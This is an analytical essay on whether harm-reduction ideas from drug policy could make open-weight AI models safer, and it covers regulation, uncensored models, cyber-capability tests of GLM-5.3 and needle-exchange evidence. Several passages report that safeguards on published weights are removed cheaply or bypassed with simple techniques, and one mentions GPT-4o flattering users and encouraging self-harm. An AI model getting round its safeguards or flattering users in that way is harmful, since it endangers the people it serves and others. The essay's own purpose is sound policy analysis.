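# Harm reduction for open-weight AI communities beyond the reach of regulation

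## Open-weight models, the limits of the law, and harm reduction

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Harm reduction means policies and practices that lower the damage a risky behaviour does without requiring people to stop it. Public health workers developed most of them for people who inject drugs. Most of the safety measures that companies and governments apply to AI depend on somebody controlling access to the model, and nobody does once a developer publishes the weights. Many different kinds of people now run these models on their own machines, where developers and regulators cannot see what they do. Health workers have methods for working with people they cannot command, but whether those methods would make this use of AI safer is an open question. The answer depends largely on who gets hurt when something goes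 wrong.

### Weights, derivatives and users

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it acquires in training, and they determine how it responds to any input. A small language model has a few billion weights, and the largest have more than a trillion. A company that keeps its weights private sells access to the model. Customers send text to the company's servers and receive a reply, and the company can log or filter their requests or close their accounts. If a company publishes its weights as a file, anyone with a copy can run the model without an account or an internet connection.

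People often call open-weight models "open source", which tends to overstate what developers release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The omission matters less for safety than it might seem, because the weights alone are enough to repurpose the model.

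Repurposing usually means fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data to change its behaviour. A clinic might fine-tune a model on its own letters, or a novelist on old drafts, for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. The result is a new file, called a derivative, which its maker can post online for others to modify in turn. Some derivatives only repackage a model, for example by storing its parameters less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Rounding each parameter to half a byte reduces that to about 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold, but makes the model somewhat worse. Redistributors, who repost other people's models, do much of this repackaging.

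Most of the traffic passes through a few hosting sites. The best known is Hugging Face, a public library of models, each ideally with a model card that describes its uses, limits and tests. Özcan and colleagues report that it hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is downloaded from the site more than three million times a month. The number of downloads is not the number of users, however, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly.

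Nobody has good data on who uses open-weight models. Researchers want the weights because some work on how models function internally requires direct access to them. Small firms want a cheap model that they can customise and that keeps their data on the premises. Hobbyists want to experiment. Companion and role-play users want a character that will talk with them at length, sometimes about sex or violence, and that no company can alter or withdraw. Criminals use the models too. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Private use must be even harder to track than business use.

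*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts users by skill instead of motive. Ordinary users run models as they find them, skilled developers fine-tune them on a single machine, professional teams can rework them thoroughly, and a few well-resourced actors have money and computing power comparable to a model developer's. The sharing of models between these tiers matters more than any tier alone, because a professional team can produce an unsafe version once and repost it, and the least skilled user can then get the same result by downloading it.

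Safeguards are measures that make a model less likely to cause harm, such as trained refusals, filtered training data or a separate filter on inputs and outputs. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute warns that people can quickly and cheaply remove most safeguards from an open-weight model after its release, though filtered training data is the most durable. An uncensored model is one whose trained refusals have been deliberately removed, and Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of such text models. Many people want one for ordinary reasons, such as writing crime fiction without refusals. Özcan and colleagues describe well-meaning users who weaken safeguards by accident while fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often fail to show the change.

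Open-weight models can harm their users or other people. Someone who relies on a companion model through a depression mostly risks harm to themselves. But Casper and colleagues also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The victims of that material suffer outsider harm, which is harm to people who did not take part in the risky activity or consent to it.

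### Where legal duties stop

AI law at the end of 2026 mostly addresses the companies that build the largest models. The European Union has gone furthest with its AI Act, which puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly whoever develops it and places it on the EU market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models, with public weights and no monetisation, are exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary.

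The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Their providers must run adversarial tests, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

The rules are much lighter for people who modify models. In the Commission's reading, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Hardly anyone comes close to that threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. By that rule, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. A hobbyist who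 fine-tunes the same model on 10 million tokens uses about 5 × 10¹⁷, roughly half a million times less than the threshold. Even for people who exceed it, the duties cover only the modification.

The Commission intends the threshold to spare developers paperwork, and for most of them it is probably the right decision. But the threshold measures computation, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Uncensored models take little computation to make, so the rule leaves out their makers too.

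The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model providers since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that on 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information.

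One EU rule extends beyond developers. On 2 December 2026, a ban took effect on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Its wording, reproduced in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), covers using such a system as well as placing it on the market, and fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that the ban binds providers only if such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and reasonable technical safeguards are missing. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices. However, the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional ends from the duties it puts on deployers, so it is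 not obvious how far the ban on use applies to someone at home.

The United States has no comparable federal statute. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, quotes a clause that rules out mandatory licensing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed-source models and that nothing in it restricts open models after release. By September, Senate negotiators wanted to go further, with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

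The binding American rules on frontier models are state laws. New York and California have both passed one, according to the law firm Pillsbury. California's applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and reserves its heavier duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. No hobbyist will meet either condition. A law against publishing weights would also face First Amendment objections, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech.

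China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues describe them as mainly about content control, intellectual property and user rights. They bind those who offer a service to the public in mainland China, but not a person running a model privately. The AI Safety Governance Framework, published by the national standards committee TC260, is guidance with no penalties. Tse and colleagues summarise the committee's advice on open releases as a call for developers and open-source communities to work together more closely on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying security obligations. This is closer to a request for peer norms, the rules that members of a group expect of one another and enforce themselves, than to ordinary regulation.

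### What "cannot reach" means

"Beyond the reach of regulation" can describe situations that have little in common. Often it just means that no legal duty applies, because of limits that legislators set and could change. For example, a hobbyist in Ohio who fine-tunes a model for private use breaks no frontier-model law, and neither does one in Lyon who stays within the one-third rule.

In other cases the duty exists, but nobody can enforce it, or nobody can yet. A week before the EU's ban on nudification tools took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The AI Act required member states to name a single contact point by August 2025, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.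 The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Money and time can fix these shortages, but they do less about the lack of evidence, because a person who generates an image at home leaves no record on anyone else's server.

Private rules have the same weakness. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

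More staff would not help with copies that have already been downloaded, because nobody can recall them. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, because other people had already downloaded the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes another withdrawal. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. The company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. A developer cannot switch off downloaded weights, but the UK AI Security Institute says that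 halting downloads can still slow their spread, and that offering a safer model can make a harmful one obsolete sooner.

Harm reduction should be compared with a law if the only problem is that no law exists, but if copies of a model are already circulating, the comparison may be with doing nothing.

Authorities still reach many users indirectly, most obviously by putting pressure on hosts. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that in July 2026 the European Commission was examining a research report which alleged that Hugging Face gave access to tools for generating non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The Commission cited both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Payment firms also have leverage. In May 2025 Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, lost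 its card processor and banned models that depict real people.

Criminal law applies to the act, whatever tool was used to commit it. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the June 2026 executive order also directs agencies to prioritise criminal enforcement against AI-enabled cyberattacks.

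Commentators disagree about how much an American ban on open-weight models would achieve. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread across the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy replies that people need a site to download the model from or a cloud company to run it on, and that a ban can apply to both. He adds that governments outlaw guns and child sexual abuse images without expecting everyone to comply.

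I suspect, though I can't prove it, that model size settles much of this disagreement. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. Most of their users therefore depend on data centres that a government can find. An 8-billion-parameter model runs on a laptop, and friends can share it on a memory stick. MacCarthy accepts that a ban would drive dangerous models underground, and he counts this as a gain because ordinary people would mostly stay away. It would also be displacement, in which an activity moves to another place or channel when one closes, and anyone who followed the models there would be harder to warn or advise.

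### Harm reduction and where it came from

Needle exchange is the standard example of harm reduction. Sharing syringes spreads HIV and hepatitis. An exchange gives people sterile syringes, takes back the used ones and does not require them to promise to quit. Other services follow the same pattern: methadone by prescription in place of street heroin, naloxone kits that let a bystander reverse an opioid overdose, and laboratories that tell people what is in their pills.

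Practitioners phrase their principles differently, but some ideas recur. One is to meet people where they are, which means starting from what they are willing to change and setting no conditions for help. Outreach workers also do this literally, by going to street corners and nightclubs instead of waiting in a clinic. Another is to deal with the worst harms first. In 1988 Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, the government's expert advisers, set out an order of aims for people who inject drugs: stop sharing equipment, then switch to drugs taken by mouth, then use less, and finally abstain.

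Harm reduction programmes also involve users in designing and running the service, because they know how the drugs are taken and other users trust them. The programmes measure their success by harm instead of use, so one that halves infections has succeeded even if drug use stays the same.

Harm reduction can operate under either prohibition or legalisation. Those policies concern what the state should permit, whereas abstinence is a goal for a person. Most needle exchanges have worked in countries where the drugs stayed illegal, and a state can legalise a drug without doing anything to make its use safer. In practice, views on harm reduction and legality are often connected. Many advocates favour decriminalisation because fear of arrest keeps people away from services, and many opponents see the services as a first step towards legalisation. Opponents also raise moral hazard, the tendency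 to take more risk when its consequences are softened or fall on someone else.

Harm reduction is older than its name. In 1926 a British government committee under Humphry Rolleston accepted that doctors could go on prescribing morphine or heroin to dependent patients who could not otherwise live normally. The more direct precedent is Dutch. In the 1970s heroin users in Rotterdam formed a Junkiebond, or junkies' union, to bargain with the authorities over treatment and policing, and users in other cities copied it. In 1984, with hepatitis B spreading and a pharmacy in central Amsterdam refusing to sell syringes to drug users, the city's union started the first well-known syringe exchange, handing out sterile syringes supplied by the municipal health service.

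AIDS turned a local arrangement into national policy. Britain opened needle exchanges from 1986, and the Advisory Council concluded in 1988 that HIV was a greater danger to individual and public health than drug misuse. Part of its reasoning was that the virus also passed to sexual partners and children who had never injected anything. Harm reduction has therefore never dealt only with people who endanger themselves. But people who took clean needles protected themselves as well as others, whereas someone who uses an image model to humiliate a classmate has no such interest in being careful.

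Governments and UN bodies adopted harm reduction unevenly. Australia made harm minimisation its national drug policy in 1985. In the United States, activists began handing out needles illegally in New Haven and Boston in 1986, and in 1988 Congress barred federal money for exchanges, a restriction it briefly lifted and then relaxed in 2016. United Nations health agencies endorsed needle exchange and opioid substitution in a joint technical guide in 2009. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which makes international drug policy, did not adopt a resolution containing the words "harm reduction" until March 2024. In July 2025 a US executive order directed the federal agency for substance abuse to stop funding harm reduction efforts that the order described as only facilitating illegal drug use.

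## The argument for applying harm reduction to open-weight AI, premise by premise

Hardly anyone has argued directly that harm reduction should guide the safety of open-weight AI. The closest text, a short 2026 post called *AI Security is Harm Reduction*, is about AI developers, not hobbyists. Its author works on AI security despite disapproving of much of what the developers are doing, and explains the choice with an example from Philadelphia. In the early 1990s, the local chapter of the AIDS activist group ACT UP began handing out clean needles around a long-established drug corner. Needles were illegal drug paraphernalia, so arrests and a legal battle followed before the city got an exemption, which still stands. Supporters said the harm would happen anyway, so there might as well be less of it, while opponents said the activists were implicitly condoning drug use. The author applies the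 supporters' reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, arguing that developers will attempt it whether or not anyone approves, so it might as well be secure.

Hobbyists differ greatly from AI companies. A company has a public address, a security team and usually a desire to keep control of its own systems, while someone who runs an uncensored model at home may have none of these.

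Other writers have argued for community-led safety, but they start from open-source software. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, report on the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners in San Francisco in November 2024. They argue that openness can make AI safer because outsiders can inspect the models and people in many places can fix problems in ways that suit their own culture.

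Pistilli and Kaffee make a similar case in Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025). They were responding to OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that screens another model's inputs or outputs using rules that developers write. They welcome the tool but point out that OpenAI kept its own policies and examples private. They also list six things still missing, including public registries of community-built safeguards and testing open to non-experts. A hackathon followed in December 2025. Chang, Jernite and Shen describe it in *Open Collaboration in Action* as a day of trying out such tools.

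None of this is evidence that community-led safety lowers harm. The Columbia paper contains a research agenda and a map of tools, and the Hugging Face post lists proposals. Hugging Face has also conceded in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that openness comes with "less risk control".

The case for harm reduction therefore has to be pieced together, mostly from writing on drug policy. It has four premises: people will go on using open-weight models whatever officials do; some measures can lower the harm each use causes; other users can reach people whom officials cannot; and any extra use the measures encourage will not cancel out the reduction in harm.

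### Whether use will continue

According to a Hugging Face count cited by François and colleagues, the number of generative AI model repositories grew from 160,000 in January 2023 to 1.57 million in November 2024. This doesn't measure how many people are involved, but the activity does not seem about to die out.

The supply of open-weight models is more fragile than the supply of heroin, though. Users depend on a fairly small number of companies that spend large sums training models and then give them away. If those companies stopped, the old models would still run, but they would fall further behind each year, and many users would probably move to closed services. The companies can delay a release or decide against it. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese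 lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

One reply is that existing models can improve without the release of a new base model, which is the expensive part. The model card for *GLM-5.3* attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training on the same base model. Z.ai has far more computing power than any hobbyist, so this is only weak evidence about what hobbyists could do, but a well-funded team could build on published weights in the same way. The premise seems likely to hold for models already circulating, especially small ones, but much less likely to hold for large, unreleased models.

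Harm reduction can be combined with efforts to limit use. In *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), the psychologist Robert MacCoun separates three strategies: discouraging people from a behaviour, getting them to do it less, and reducing the damage when they do it. Someone can oppose the release of a dangerous model and still want the people who have it to use it more safely.

### Whether anyone can make each use less harmful

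People who download a model often start with very little protection, so there should be room to improve it. François and colleagues note that most closed models come with some built-in safety mechanisms, such as filters on inputs and outputs, while developers who use open models have to find and add their own. ROOST, which builds open safety tools, adds in *Safety Tooling needs Open Tech* that small developers often lack the resources to make such tools and sometimes cannot get access to existing ones.

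*Harm Reduction: A Misnomer* (2020) argues that harm reduction programmes pick the harms they will reduce and fail to count the rest. Supervised injection sites, for example, prevent overdose deaths and infections but leave the addiction and the family's suffering in place. An AI programme could easily make the same mistake. A forum for companion models might promote a filter for messages about self-harm and report how many it blocked, but fail to track its members' growing isolation from other people.

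This criticism is right about measurement, but it does not show that the programmes fail. An overdose death that a site prevents is still a gain, unless the uncounted harms grow as a result or some other policy would have done more. The article suggests a successful abstinence programme might do more. An equivalent for open-weight AI is hard to identify, since nobody knows who most of the users are.

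A more serious problem is that many of these measures work only for people who want them. Someone who wants sexual images of a classmate, for example, will turn the filter off.

### Whether peers can reach people whom officials cannot

Drug users listen to each other partly because talking to officials can get them arrested. Most open-weight users are doing nothing illegal and don't fear arrest, so peers have less of an advantage over officials here. But peers still know the software and are already in the places where people ask for help with it. Relatedly, Hugging Face's *Preserving Agency* recommends treating users as partners who help design safeguards.

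But an open-weight community may not want more safety. Some groups form because their members dislike refusals, and they will recommend an uncensored model to a newcomer who asks for advice. A person can also download a model without ever speaking to anyone, whereas a heroin user in 1980s Amsterdam would have found it harder to avoid contact with others. The people who most need protection from AI misuse are often not users. François and colleagues say that one of the field's main gaps is that the communities most affected by AI harms have too few ways to take part.

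Peer influence need not depend on conversation. A redistributor who packages a popular model decides which version thousands of strangers get and what warning they see first. If a few redistributors adopted better habits, the change would reach people who never read a forum, though not anyone who went looking for a worse version. Public health trials are a better guide than intuition to how much peers change behaviour, if at all.

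### How much extra use would cancel the gain

The last premise is the most contested in drug policy. *Drugs and Drug Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that lowering the risk of any given pattern of drug-taking could increase the total damage to users and others, because more people may take drugs or the same people may take more.

A little arithmetic shows how much extra use it would take. Marlatt, in *Harm Reduction: Come as You Are*, quotes a drug policy working group that expressed total harm as total use multiplied by the average harm per unit of use. Write U for use and h for harm per use, so that total harm is U × h. Now suppose that a measure cuts harm per use by a fraction r and raises use by a fraction g. Total harm becomes

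U(1 + g) × h(1 − r).

This is less than U × h only if (1 + g)(1 − r) < 1. Dividing by (1 − r) and subtracting 1 gives the break-even rule:

g < r / (1 − r).

If a measure cuts harm per use by 30%, r is 0.3, and use can grow by 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%, before total harm returns to its original level. If the measure halves harm per use, use can double before that happens.

These margins look generous, but they assume that the measure works on all of the harm. Let f be the share of harm that comes from deliberate misuse, and suppose that the measure does nothing about it. Only the remaining share, 1 − f, shrinks by r, so average harm per use falls by r(1 − f). That takes the place of r in the rule:

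g < r(1 − f) / (1 − r(1 − f)).

The table gives the largest growth in use that does not raise total harm. With r at 0.5 and f at 0.8, the effective reduction is only 0.1, so use can grow by up to 0.1 / 0.9, or 11%.

| Cut in the harm that the measure affects | No deliberate misuse | Half of harm is deliberate | 80% of harm is deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 18% | 6% |
| 50% | 100% | 33% | 11% |
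| 90% | 900% | 82% | 22% |

Even a perfect measure (r = 1) has a limit of (1 − f) / f, which is 25% when 80% of the harm is deliberate. For open-weight AI, the share of harm that comes from deliberate misuse may therefore matter more than how well the measure works, and nobody has a good estimate of that share.

The rule's most doubtful assumption is that all kinds of use grow equally. In the earlier case of r = 0.5 and f = 0.8, if the measure attracts only ordinary users and deliberate misuse stays the same, ordinary use can double before total harm returns to its old level. If it attracts only people who mean harm, misuse can grow by only 12.5% before that happens. Advice on avoiding bad medical answers would probably attract ordinary users, if anyone. A guide that also made a model easier to install might attract both groups.

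The rule also assumes that new users are no more careless than old ones, and it counts harm to any person equally. If people take more risk each time they use a model because they feel protected, r has to be the reduction that remains after accounting for that extra risk. Researchers have measured this kind of moral hazard in other fields, but r, g and f are all unknown for open-weight AI. Drug policy has long faced a similar measurement problem. *Setting goals for drug policy* recommends minimising total harm, with lower use as a principal means, but calls the available measures of drug use poor and those of harm even worse.

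The same arithmetic applies to restrictions. BOCSAR, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, gives the example of an intervention that cuts drug use by 10% but raises the average harm per unit by 20%. Total harm then rises by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). Some people think police crackdowns on street drug markets have this effect, because users who are reluctant to carry clean equipment share needles instead. The result could be similar if a large host removed a group of models and their users moved to a site with no warnings or moderation. It would depend on how many people stopped using the models and how much more harm the average use caused on the new site.

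Total harm can also fall while harm to outsiders rises. Suppose users suffer 60 units of harm and people who never use a model suffer 40. A measure halves the harm per use to users, does nothing to reduce the harm per use to outsiders, and raises use by 20%. Users now suffer 36 units and outsiders 48, so the total has dropped from 100 to 84 even though outsiders are worse off. MacCoun and Martin (2008) warn that their framework, which judges policies by their consequences, will not appeal to everyone. In drug policy, people who reject it often object to helping with something they consider wrong. In this example, someone could accept every number and still object that the outsiders never agreed to suffer more so that users could suffer less.

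### Who bears the harm, and whether anyone intended it

It helps to sort AI harms both by who bears them (the user, a particular victim, or the public at large) and by intent. François and colleagues distinguish intentional harms, unintentional harms, and harms that come from deploying a system before it is ready. They also separate the maker's intent from the user's. They compare a system built to cause harm to a weapon, and a general-purpose system to a hammer, which people can misuse deliberately or carelessly. Recklessness, where someone knows of a risk and goes ahead anyway, deserves its own category because warnings and peer pressure may affect it.

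| | The user bears it | A particular victim bears it | The public bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accident** | A model gives a user a wrong drug dose, and the user trusts it | A clinic's fine-tuned model puts one patient's diagnosis in another's letter | A coding model repeats the same security flaw in many programs |
| **Recklessness** | Someone takes dosing advice from a model they know to be unreliable | Someone posts a fake image of a colleague as a joke | A redistributor reposts a model despite signs that its safeguards no longer work |
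| **Malice** | Someone hides harmful code in a model file that others download | A student makes sexual images of a classmate | A criminal uses a model to attack a hospital network |

Needle exchange and similar programs mostly deal with harm to users, from accident or recklessness. Users have a reason to take the advice in these cases, and the first version of the break-even rule is a fair guide. Accidents that hurt other people are similar, since the clinic does not want to mix up its letters. Recklessness towards others is harder to address, because the person who posts the image loses nothing by it unless somebody makes them care. A peer norm might help with that.

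A malicious user does not cooperate, so a measure has to work on someone or something else. The host can check files for hidden code, a school can help a victim get images taken down, and a hospital can fix its software. These steps reduce the harm from misuse without persuading the person responsible, so the share f that a programme cannot affect is not entirely fixed. But they are ordinary security and victim support, and the case for them does not depend on harm reduction.

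Intent is also hard to observe. François and colleagues point out that it can change over time, and a person who downloads a capable coding model to learn about security may later be tempted to use it to attack someone.

### Rare catastrophes

Averages work well for frequent harms but badly when a single event could outweigh all the others. Suppose a model causes 1,000 units of ordinary harm a year and also brings a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a disaster that causes a million units, which adds another 1,000 units a year on average. A harm reduction measure then halves the ordinary harm but draws in enough new users to double the chance of disaster. On average, it prevents 500 units of harm a year and adds 1,000, a net increase. But in 998 years out of 1,000 no disaster happens, and anyone who looked at the records from those years would conclude that the measure had cut harm in half.

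The break-even rule can in principle include such events in the average, but nobody could estimate that average, because it would take thousands of years of records to tell a chance of one in a thousand from two in a thousand. The number of users also matters less, since one capable person with bad intentions can cause such an event.

This worry is most concrete for cyberattacks. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic published tests of GLM-5.3 by its own researchers, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. GLM-5.3 came close to Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had judged too dangerous for general release in April because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, summarises the scores. One test asked the models to build a complete attack on a known bug in the Chrome browser's JavaScript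 engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Another test set 100 tasks that required taking full control of an open-source program. GLM-5.3 managed 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. Those numbers are small, but the earlier models GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had managed none.

One of the researchers also had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer.

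Fasano and colleagues could get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. But anyone else who runs the weights can leave out the screening and monitoring, and Vonk puts the cost of removing the model's remaining restraints at about $1,200. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open releases are dangerous, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks twelve days earlier.

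Holding back closed models delays access to their capabilities for only a limited time. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model, released in June 2026, had cyber capabilities similar to those of a closed model from February 2026 and general capabilities similar to those of one from December 2025. The UK AI Security Institute also tested GLM-5.2 and put the gap in cyber capability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview within about five months.

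This is a strong objection to harm reduction. Even if community norms made 99 out of 100 users of such a model more careful, the remaining user could still use it to attack a hospital.

### The marginal-risk reply

Supporters of open models answer that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. People in cybersecurity have long made this argument about publishing hacking tools. François and colleagues quote the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which described a general consensus that such tools help defenders more than attackers, who will often get them anyway. Saxe (2026) applies this argument to AI in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He argues that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants, and that attackers have for years had AI that can write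 deceptive messages, but it hasn't transformed their operations. He adds that defenders outnumber attackers and can check their own software before releasing it.

GLM-5.3 offered a partial test. In October 2026, more than a month after its release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed, and that even an open-weight Mythos in April would have looked more like "an acceleration than a step change in risk". A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim but says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He notes that finding a flaw is one of several steps in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but a criminal would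 still have to get people to visit the page.

The disclosures do not settle the matter. More of them could mean that attackers have better tools, or that defenders are using the same tools to find and fix flaws, as Saxe hopes. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. Two months is also a short time to look for rare disasters, and it would probably pass without one even if the yearly risk had risen a great deal.

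Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. If each new open model is compared only with the last one, every release can appear to add little risk even as the total grows large. The marginal-risk argument is also strongest for skilled attackers, who had other options, and weaker for people who could not have written an attack without a model to do it for them.

Only the risk that a harm reduction measure itself adds should count against it, because the measure did not put the weights on the internet. A warning on the model card of GLM-5.3 does not help an attacker, and neither does a free guard model that small companies can run alongside it. The catastrophe objection is mainly a reason not to release weights with dangerous abilities, and it has little force against measures like these. It does count against a measure that makes those abilities easier to use, such as a simple installer for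 GLM-5.3 that comes with safety advice, because everyone would get the installer but only careful users would read the advice.

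## Trials and reviews of harm reduction services

The break-even rule needs a value for r, the share of harm that a measure removes from each use. Researchers have estimated similar values for drug services for decades. The estimates differ by service and by type of harm. They also depend on which groups each study compared, because very few studies assigned people to a service at random.

Most results in this field are ratios. A ratio of 0.6 means roughly 40% less harm among people who used a service than among people who did not, and a ratio above 1 means more harm. The 95% interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes 1, the data are consistent with the service having made no difference.

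### Needle programmes, HIV and hepatitis C

Supplying sterile syringes should help prevent both HIV and hepatitis C, which spread through blood, but the evidence is better for HIV. *Needle exchange programs for the prevention of hepatitis C virus infection* (Davis, Daily and colleagues, 2017) cites a meta-analysis of 12 studies that found an HIV ratio of 0.66 (95% interval 0.42 to 1.01) for programme users compared with non-users, and 0.42 (0.22 to 0.81) in the better-quality studies.

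Davis and colleagues pooled four studies that followed injectors over time and found that programme users caught hepatitis C at about twice the rate of non-users (ratio 2.05, interval 1.39 to 3.03). Two other studies reported odds ratios, which came to 0.51 when pooled. The interval is very wide (0.05 to 5.15) because one study found a large benefit and the other found possible harm. A Cochrane review by Platt and colleagues, also from 2017, estimated a ratio of 0.79 for well-used needle programmes, again with a wide interval (0.39 to 1.61).

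When needle exchange clients catch hepatitis C more often than other injectors, selection is a likelier explanation than harm from the exchange, since it is hard to see how a sterile needle could give anyone the virus. People who go to an exchange may inject more often, or with more partners, than people who stay away. Suppose that high-risk injectors have a 30% chance of infection each year and low-risk injectors a 5% chance, and that a programme cuts each client's risk by a third. If 80% of clients are high-risk, 16.7% of clients catch the virus in a year. If only 20% of non-clients are high-risk, 10% of non-clients do. The clients' rate is then 1.67 times the non-clients' rate, even though the programme has cut it from 25%.

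Researchers can try to correct for selection by comparing clients with non-clients who inject in similar ways. Three of the four studies behind the figure of 2.05 made no such adjustment. The fourth, from Vancouver, made some adjustment, though it is unclear what for, and still found a ratio of 2.56. Selection is therefore a plausible explanation for the hepatitis C results, but nobody has shown that it accounts for all of them.

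Random assignment would remove the problem, but Davis and colleagues consider it highly unethical to deny people a service that might protect them. In *Effectiveness of needle and syringe Programmes in people who inject drugs*, Fernandes, Cary and colleagues (2017) examined 13 reviews covering 133 relevant studies and found four randomised trials. They too concluded that needle programmes reduce HIV, with mixed results for hepatitis C, and noted that most of the underlying studies were of low quality.

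Hepatitis C may also be harder to prevent than HIV because it passes between people more easily. *The Berlin Hepatitis C Manifesto* argues that services therefore need higher standards and wider coverage to stop it. Davis and colleagues add that new infections have occurred in people who reported never sharing a needle, possibly because they shared spoons or filters. A programme that hands out only syringes would not prevent infection by that route.

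### What substitution treatment adds

Methadone and buprenorphine, the usual drugs in opioid substitution treatment, last longer than heroin and prevent withdrawal, so patients have less reason to inject and do it less often. Sterile needles make each injection safer.

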